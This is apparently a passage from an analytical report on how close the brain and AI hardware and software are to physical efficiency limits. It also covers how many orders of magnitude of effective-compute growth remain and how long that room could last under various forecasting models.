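| Language learned from, in tokens | about 2 × 10⁸ | 1.5 × 10¹³ (Llama 3 8B) |
| Storage, in bits | 4.7 × 10¹⁴ to 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.6 × 10¹³ (1.6 trillion parameters at 16 bits) |

### Is the brain near a physical limit?

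If evolution has already pushed the brain's efficiency close to a physical limit, hardware that matches it has little room left to improve. Cannell argues that it has, mainly because of the energy needed to send signals along wires. He treats a wire as a chain of segments about a nanometer long, each of which uses 0.1 to 1 electronvolt to pass on a bit, depending on how reliable the signal must be. The total is roughly 10 to 100 femtojoules per bit for each millimeter, about what wires on real chips use.

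The brain contains about a million kilometers of nerve fibres and branches. At an average of 10 bits per second, Cannell's model gives a minimum of 0.1 to 1 watt for signalling. Estimates of the brain's actual power use are within about a factor of ten of this, so he concludes that the brain is near the limit for a computer with its wiring.

Cannell argues that the same reasoning explains why neurons are so slow. They fire at most about 1,000 times per second, a million times slower than a chip's clock. Running the same circuits at a gigahertz would take about 10 megawatts instead of 10 watts. A smaller brain would have shorter wires, but he calculates that a brain one-tenth as wide with the same power would reach about 1,180 kelvin if it could lose heat only by radiation.

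Readers objected that neither brains nor chips depend on radiation for cooling. Blood carries heat out of the brain, and a pump can move heat from a small computer to a large radiator. One reader of *Brain Efficiency* calculated that water flowing at 100 meters per second through pipes with a total cross-section of 0.01 square meters could remove 400 megawatts of heat. Heat still makes dense chips harder to build, but it doesn't set the limit that Cannell's calculation suggests.

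The physics of the wires drew more serious criticism. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* points out that physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit but not for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Cannell replied that he meant conventional computers, which discard the energy of each signal, and agreed that he should say so more often, so his limit is an engineering estimate.

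Even for ordinary electrical wires, 10 femtojoules per bit per millimeter is not a minimum. A contestant in the 2023 prize contest on Cannell's claims gave the example of a 100-meter coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal. About 0.91 watts turn into heat along the way, and the cable can carry up to 160 billion bits per second, so the loss is about 0.06 femtojoules per bit per millimeter, less than a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. This refutes the general law, but the cable is far too thick for a chip, so the example doesn't show that tiny wires could do as well.

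Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, rejected the model of a wire as a chain of segments that each copy a bit from their neighbor, because when the voltage at one end of a short wire on a chip rises smoothly, the voltage along the rest of the wire rises with it almost at once. The contest's organizer had been very sympathetic to Cannell's view and ended up much more skeptical.

Unlike metal wires, nerve fibres carry signals as spikes, in which ions (electrically charged atoms) rush through the cell membrane. The cell then has to spend energy pumping them back. Spikes travel at no more than 100 meters per second, while signals in a chip's wires move at about half the speed of light. Scientific American's *Faster, Smaller, Better* reports that the fibres may already be at or near their physical limit, but that limit applies to fibres made of living cells.

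In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel mentions cases in which biological systems use billions of molecules to transmit roughly 5 bits. He thinks it very unlikely that the brain's computation is anywhere near the Landauer limit.

Evolution could use only materials that cells can grow and maintain, and only algorithms that slow neurons can run. One of Cannell's critics suggests that evolution would have missed an image-processing method that uses fewer operations but needs 1,000 of them in sequence, because neurons firing 1,000 times per second would take a second per image. Cannell answers that parallel methods with memory close by use so much less energy sending signals along wires that they are usually more efficient anyway. Both points are plausible, but neither Cannell nor the critic measures how much efficiency the brain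 loses by being slow.

### What the cortex spends on communication

*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) estimates how much energy the cortex, the brain's outer layer, uses for computation and for communication. Computation, in which a neuron combines its inputs, uses about 0.1 watts. Long-distance communication, which includes the spikes and other processes that carry the result elsewhere, uses about 3.5 watts. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave 0.2 watts for computation and a ratio of just over 20, so the exact split depends on the accounting, but communication uses far more energy in both versions.

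This supports Cannell's view that wires determine the brain's energy use. But Levy and Calvert calculate that the neurons' computation uses about 10⁸ times as much energy as the physical ideal, so their work doesn't support the stronger claim that the brain is near thermodynamic limits. They find that neurons deliver the most bits per joule with about 2,000 successful inputs each, close to the 2,500 they derive from anatomical and physiological data. Evolution seems to have tuned the brain well for energy use, given the components available.

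Ma and Guo (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain*. They estimate that the brain performs 6.24 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per second at 79% of the Landauer limit's efficiency. Their figures come from a theory of how simulated clusters of neurons repeat long patterns of activity. The theory also implies that the brain can store at most 7.48 × 10¹⁸ bytes. By their synapse count, that is more than 100,000 bits per synapse, whereas microscopy suggests 4.7 bits. Without an independent test of the theory, the audit is the better guide.

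### What the comparison can support

The human brain sets a lower bound on what physics allows. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms, runs on 20 watts, and can do everything that people do after a few decades of learning, starting from less than a gigabyte of genetic information. People's brains use about the same power but differ widely in ability, so an average brain is probably not the best that even biology allows. The comparison does not prove that silicon chips can match the brain or limit how far a different design could exceed it.

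The bound is weak when expressed in FLOPs, because Carlsmith's range for the computation needed to match a brain includes both 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOPs per second. If 10¹³ is enough, training Grok 4 took 50,000 times the computation of a human lifetime, and the room for better learning methods could be enormous. If matching a brain takes 10¹⁷, training Grok 4 took only 5 times the computation of a lifetime.

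Large models also have abilities that people lack, and some of their training compute went into those abilities. Someone who read 250 words a minute without a break would need about 85,000 years to get through Llama 3's training text. Models trained on that much text can answer questions on more subjects, and in more languages, than any one person can. The 10²⁴ FLOPs of a lifetime are therefore an estimate of the compute needed to learn one person's abilities. A system that also had a model's breadth might need much more.

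## How much room is left, in orders of magnitude

In March 2025, Forethought estimated how far better software, better chips and more chips could each raise effective compute before reaching physical limits, then added the estimates together. The estimates leave aside regulation and other human constraints, and Forethought calls the result a rough research note.

| Source of the gain | Orders of magnitude | Basis |
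|---|---|---|
| Better software | about 12 | Comparison with human learning |
| Better chips | about 6, of which 2 with the present kind of chip | Landauer limit and CMOS estimate |
| More chips, on energy captured on Earth | about 5 | Sunlight that reaches Earth |
| More chips, on all the sun's energy | about 9 more | Solar panels in space |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude with energy captured on Earth and 32 with all of the sun's energy. Only the software figure applies to a fixed amount of computation, because better chips give more operations for a fixed amount of energy and more chips make the compute budget larger.

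The figure of 2 orders of magnitude for present chips comes from the 200-fold estimate for CMOS. The more defensible range of 10 to 60 times is 1 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. The figure of 6 comes from Forethought, which takes today's efficiency as about 10¹³ FLOPs per joule and derives a maximum of 3 × 10¹⁹ from the Landauer limit, a gap of 6.5 orders of magnitude. If a machine erases a bit at every gate, the limit is about 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs per joule, which leaves 5.3 orders of magnitude.

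Forethought uses electricity supply to estimate how far the number of chips could grow. Data centers used 1% to 1.5% of the world's electricity, and AI accounted for 10% to 20% of that, so AI used 0.1% to 0.3%. Forethought thinks this share could rise 100-fold and that solar power on Earth could increase the total energy supply 3,000-fold, for a combined factor of 300,000. People now use roughly 20 terawatts of energy in all forms, so 3,000 times as much would be about a third of the sunlight that reaches Earth. This is physically possible, but only the first 100-fold increase matters for the next few decades.

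### The software estimate

Forethought estimated the room left for software improvement by comparing the 10²⁴ FLOPs of a human lifetime of learning with the training compute of GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. If GPT-6 were as far ahead of GPT-4 in training compute as GPT-4 was ahead of GPT-2, OpenAI would train it with about 10²⁹ FLOPs. Forethought assumed that a FLOP is as useful in such a model as in a brain, so the model would need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn about as much. Learning methods as good as the brain's would therefore save 5 orders of magnitude. Forethought added 4 to 10 more for ways to learn better than the brain does, for a total of 9 to 15, with 12 in the middle.

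Training compute has not followed the version numbers. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, OpenAI probably chose not to spend the time and compute on a larger run for GPT-5 because of market pressure. In September 2026, Epoch AI still gave Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs, as the largest known training run. An informal forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, puts the largest recent models at about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs and names Anthropic's Mythos 5 as the probable example. The same calculation with these figures gives:

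| Training compute | Gap to a human lifetime | With 4 to 10 added | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁹ FLOPs (Forethought's GPT-6) | 5 | 9 to 15 | 12 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs (forum estimate) | 3.1 | 7.1 to 13.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOPs (Grok 4) | 2.7 | 6.7 to 12.7 | 9.7 |

The gap is 200 times smaller for Grok 4 than for the imagined GPT-6. Across the full range for a human lifetime, 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOPs, the gap for Grok 4 could be 0.7 to 4.7 orders of magnitude.

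The comparison only works if the model and the person are equally able, so the smaller figure is not necessarily the better one. If present methods would need 10²⁸ FLOPs to match a person, the gap is 4 orders of magnitude, regardless of the size of the largest training run so far. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses 10²⁸ FLOPs for a future AI that could replace every researcher at an AI company. It allows for a gap of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude, which brings its total to between 6 and 16. However, part of the gap comes from a large model's greater breadth and is not wasted computation.

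### Where the 4 to 10 come from

Most of the total is the allowance for exceeding the brain's efficiency, which also comes from Davidson and Houlden. They list seven ways a learner could be more efficient than a person and guess the gain from each.

| Improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for each synapse | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 to 10 times, or more |
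| Better teaching material | 3 to 300 times |
| No biological constraints, such as slow signals and learning rules that use only nearby synapses | 3 to 100 times |
| The best traits of all people combined | 3 to 10 times |
| Fundamentally better learning algorithms | 3 to 30 times |
| Copies that share their internal states instead of talking | 3 to 10 times |

If a factor of 3 counts as half an order of magnitude, the low ends of the estimated gains multiply to 10⁴ and the high ends to 10¹⁴. Davidson and Houlden considered 10¹⁴ extremely high and suspected that some gains overlapped, so they lowered the upper end to 10¹⁰.

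Some of the gains have been roughly calculated. To calculate the gain from combining the best traits of all people, Davidson and Houlden estimate that doubling a lifetime's computation corresponds to about 30 IQ points, so 100 points would take about 10 times as much computation. The calculation for more data is the most detailed. If each of the 10⁹ seconds of a lifetime's learning counts as one token and each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses as one parameter, the brain gets 0.00001 tokens per parameter, whereas the recommended ratio under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law is about 20. According to code that the researcher Tamay Besiroglu wrote for this comparison, a model trained at the recommended ratio would reach the same loss as the brain with 4.5 orders of magnitude less compute.

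The result depends heavily on counting one token per second. Cannell estimates that a lifetime's sensory input is about 10¹⁵ bits after compression. At ten bits per token, that is 10¹⁴ tokens, or one per synapse. The brain would then be short of data by a factor of 20 instead of 2 million, and most of the gain would disappear. Nobody has shown that the transformer scaling law applies to brains.

Most of the other gains are guesses. When Davidson posted *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked why better learning algorithms should give at most a 30-fold gain and not 300-fold or 3-million-fold. Davidson replied that he had interviewed people about possible improvements and how large they might be, then had others review the results. He called the item on better algorithms "especially ungrounded" and agreed that the true uncertainty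 is much wider than his range. Another reader found that the high ends multiplied to 10¹⁴, not the 10¹² the paper first gave. Davidson corrected the total but kept the upper end at 10 orders of magnitude, so that figure rests on his judgement of what is plausible.

He defended the list by saying it still contains some information. The interviews could have turned up no large improvements on the brain, but they turned up several. That is a reason to believe there is considerable room beyond the brain, though it helps little in choosing between 4 and 14 orders of magnitude.

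### What the gains apply to

Davidson and Houlden estimate what a fixed amount of training compute could achieve with better methods. The compute needed for a fixed ability cannot fall nearly as far. If methods 10 orders of magnitude better than the brain's could be used to reduce compute instead, 10¹⁴ FLOPs would be enough to train a system as able as a person. That budget would train the 8-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 tokens, or a few pages of text. Davidson and Houlden similarly note that nobody could train a human-level system with the compute of one run of GPT-4.

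Epoch AI has found that the compute needed to match GPT-2's performance fell by 2 orders of magnitude in three years, and it has found no gains much larger than that. Davidson and Houlden mention this as a reason to doubt a gain of 10 or more orders of magnitude. A reader on LessWrong pointed out that Epoch's figure measures the compute needed for a fixed ability, which has less room to fall, and Davidson agreed that this weakens the argument. No similar measurement compares the best model that a GPT-2-sized budget can train today with the best that it could train in 2019.

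Some of the gains also apply only to certain abilities. Training a specialist in AI research only on relevant data saves compute by leaving out subjects like poetry and history, but the model gives up breadth. Obscure facts take up about as much space in new models as in old ones, so better methods will probably not help a model of fixed size store many more of them. The compute needed to train a model to a given level of reasoning could fall by a factor of a million while the compute needed for a given level of factual recall hardly falls at all.

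### Diminishing returns before the limit

Progress can slow long before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden describe this with a number r, which is how many times software doubles in efficiency when total research effort doubles. If AI systems do the research, better software also means more research, and progress then speeds up as long as r is above 1. Each doubling takes

2^(p × (1/r − 1))

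times as long as the one before, where p, about 0.3, measures how much extra researchers help when they work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden assume that r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. From their middle estimate of 1.2, it drops to 1 after a sixth of the distance. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, progress starts to slow after fewer than 2. Halfway to the limit, r is 0.6 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the last.

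The value of 1.2 is uncertain. Davidson and Houlden start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, double it because better training also makes models more capable, raise it to 4 for improvements made after the main training run, and then lower it in three steps, to 3, 1.7 and 1.2. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6. They also say that returns could fall much sooner than they assume, or hold up until the last order of magnitude.

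One reason for the reductions is that testing new methods takes compute. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles for a developer with a fixed stock of chips, which are the limit on how many experiments it can run at once and the time needed to train each new generation of models. It still concludes that software is probably improving faster than the required research effort is growing. When Davidson and Houlden added retraining time to their model, the results hardly changed. Neither analysis establishes how many of the remaining improvements would show up only in very large experiments. Since some past innovations, including the transformer, helped large models more than small ones, a developer with a fixed budget could miss important improvements.

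### Do the gains multiply?

Adding orders of magnitude assumes that the gains multiply, but some of them overlap. For example, low-precision arithmetic makes a chip more efficient, but a model can use it only if the training method tolerates the lower precision. Estimates of software gains and chip gains could therefore both include the same gain.

Gains can also interfere with each other. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* compares a 2026 model trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOPs to a 2028 model trained with 2 × 10²⁸, about 15 times as many. The later model would activate a smaller share of its parameters for each token, which should double the gain in effective compute to 30 times. But it would have 4.5 times less data than it needs, and the post's guess is that this reduces the gain to about 20 times.

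A LessWrong reader of the paper by Davidson and Houlden objected to treating software as a single number, because training efficiency, efficiency in use and quality are different. The reader also said that a method that works today may fail at 10 or 100 times the scale. Another reader noted that much recent progress came from training on existing text, which more researchers cannot produce again. Davidson said that neglecting data was one of the biggest weaknesses of his model. He expects that AI systems would have to create much of their own training data, and that some of it could teach useful skills better than web pages do.

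### What the room buys in loss

By the scaling laws for text, multiplying effective compute by G divides the reducible loss by G^b. The two fits to the Farseer runs have b = 0.127 with a floor of 0.45, and b = 0.072 with a floor of 0.03. For a model that starts with a total loss of 2.0, they predict:

| Gain in effective compute | Loss, Hoffmann's formula | Loss, formula with k |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.61 | 1.70 |
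| 100 times (chips of the present kind) | 1.31 | 1.44 |
| 10^9.7 times (software, from Grok 4) | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| 10¹² times (software, Forethought) | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The first factor of 10 lowers the loss by 0.3 to 0.4. Under Hoffmann's formula, going from the lower software estimate to the higher one, a 200-fold difference, lowers it by less than 0.05, because the model has almost reached the loss floor. Under the other formula, it lowers the loss by about 0.12. The uncertainty about the floor therefore matters about as much as the uncertainty about software.

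These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data, which come from models with at most 6.4 billion parameters. They also assume that the model grows along with its effective compute. At a fixed number of parameters, the loss would stop falling much sooner unless better methods also made each parameter contribute more.

Past models give a rough idea of what such gains mean for abilities, although loss doesn't translate directly into them. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year, through more computation and better software combined. OpenAI went from GPT-2 to ChatGPT in three years and from ChatGPT to its reasoning model o3 in three more, so at that rate each step corresponds to about a thousandfold increase in effective compute. A software gain of 9.7 orders of magnitude would equal slightly more than three further steps, without any additional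 chips.

### How many years the room could last

How long the software room would last depends on the rate of progress. The table uses yearly gains of 1.6-fold and 2.8-fold, estimated from past models, and the fivefold gain that METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes for early 2026.

| Software room | 1.6 times a year | 2.8 times a year | 5 times a year |
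|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7 orders of magnitude | 33 years | 15 years | 10 years |
| 9.7 | 48 years | 22 years | 14 years |
| 12.7 | 62 years | 28 years | 18 years |

Davidson and Houlden convert their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude into 6 to 16 years using a tenfold yearly rate that includes growth in compute. They attribute half of that progress to software, so software alone would take 12 to 32 years at the recent pace.

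Growth in compute will probably slow sooner. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Chips have become about 1.4 times as efficient each year, so the remaining factor of about 3.6 has to come from using more energy for each run. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs, which is a factor of 1.7 a year. The power each run draws has to double roughly every year to supply the rest.

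At H100 efficiency, Grok 4's training took almost 100 gigawatt-hours. If the energy per run kept growing 3.6-fold a year, a single run would use as much electricity by 2035 as the world generates in a year, about 31,000 terawatt-hours. That will not happen, so growth has to slow within the next decade.

The largest AI data center that Epoch AI knows of, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100 processors, a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts and a capital cost of $35 billion. At peak speed, it could perform about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOPs in 100 days. Reaching Forethought's 10²⁹ FLOPs in the same time would take 17 such sites, with about 18 gigawatts and $585 billion. Real training runs stay well below peak speed, so they would need more than this, though more efficient chips would reduce the requirements.

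Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the record would grow another 16-fold by early 2029, but one site would then cost hundreds of billions of dollars. For comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose less than twofold, from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

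Total chip production sets another limit. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A company's compute can grow faster than the industry's only if the company takes a larger share. The peak speed of all AI chips sold grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. If that rate continued and OpenAI's compute grew fivefold a year, OpenAI would use every AI chip in the world by about 2029. After that, its compute could grow only as fast as chip production.

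Production in turn needs electricity. If chips become 1.4 times as efficient each year, a 2.6-fold annual rise in speed requires about 1.9 times as much power each year. AI's share of the world's electricity would then rise from 0.1–0.3% to 10–30% in about seven years. At their present pace, chips would not reach the 200-fold gain in efficiency until 2038, and software would take longer to reach the middle estimate, so money and power are likely to limit progress first.

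Training compute for the largest runs now grows fivefold a year. If better software multiplies that by 2.8, effective compute grows about 14-fold a year. If the energy available for each run stopped growing, better chips and software would still give about 3.9-fold a year. The 3.9-fold figure assumes that software research would continue at the same pace even if developers could no longer increase the compute for their experiments.

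### The limit in forecasting models

Forecasters who estimate when AI will automate its own development have to decide whether software has a ceiling. METR's model, by Thomas Kwa, has none. Kwa writes the growth of software efficiency S as

S′ = R × S^(1−β),

where R is research output and β, between 0.3 and 1, measures how much harder improvements become to find. If β is 0.5, ten times as much total research makes software 100 times as efficient. If β is 1, it makes software only ten times as efficient. Returns diminish, but S can grow forever.

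Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly, from twofold in 2030 to 1.25-fold in 2058. In most of his simulations, software becomes between a thousand and ten million times as efficient by 2035, though he gives a hundred million as the upper end in one list of results. The low estimate of the remaining room for software improvement, recalculated from Grok 4, is a factor of about five million. A ceiling there would cut short Kwa's fastest simulations but hardly affect the others. He thinks superhuman AI researchers will arrive before 2036 unless developers deliberately slow down or progress stalls, for example because growth in compute and staff slows around 2030 and developers find no new way to use resources well.

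*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a simpler method to predict when AI can do all of a developer's coding. It assumes that the speedup from AI assistance, minus one, grows exponentially. An exponential has no ceiling either, so the method is suited only to milestones that come well before any limit on software.

The more detailed *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the team behind the scenario *AI 2027*, does include a ceiling, and its simulations end with AI leveling off at "the limits of intelligence". The team omits this ceiling when analyzing whether progress would speed up on its own, because it usually slows the path to superintelligence only somewhat. The team expects the supply of compute for experiments to matter more once AI has automated coding.

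In Davidson and Houlden's model, where the ceiling lies matters mainly for the most extreme outcomes. They put the chance at about 60% that automated research would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and at about 20% that it would compress more than ten. In reply to the reader who corrected his sum, Davidson raised his upper estimate of the room for improvement beyond the brain from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one barely changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose by about 10 percentage points.
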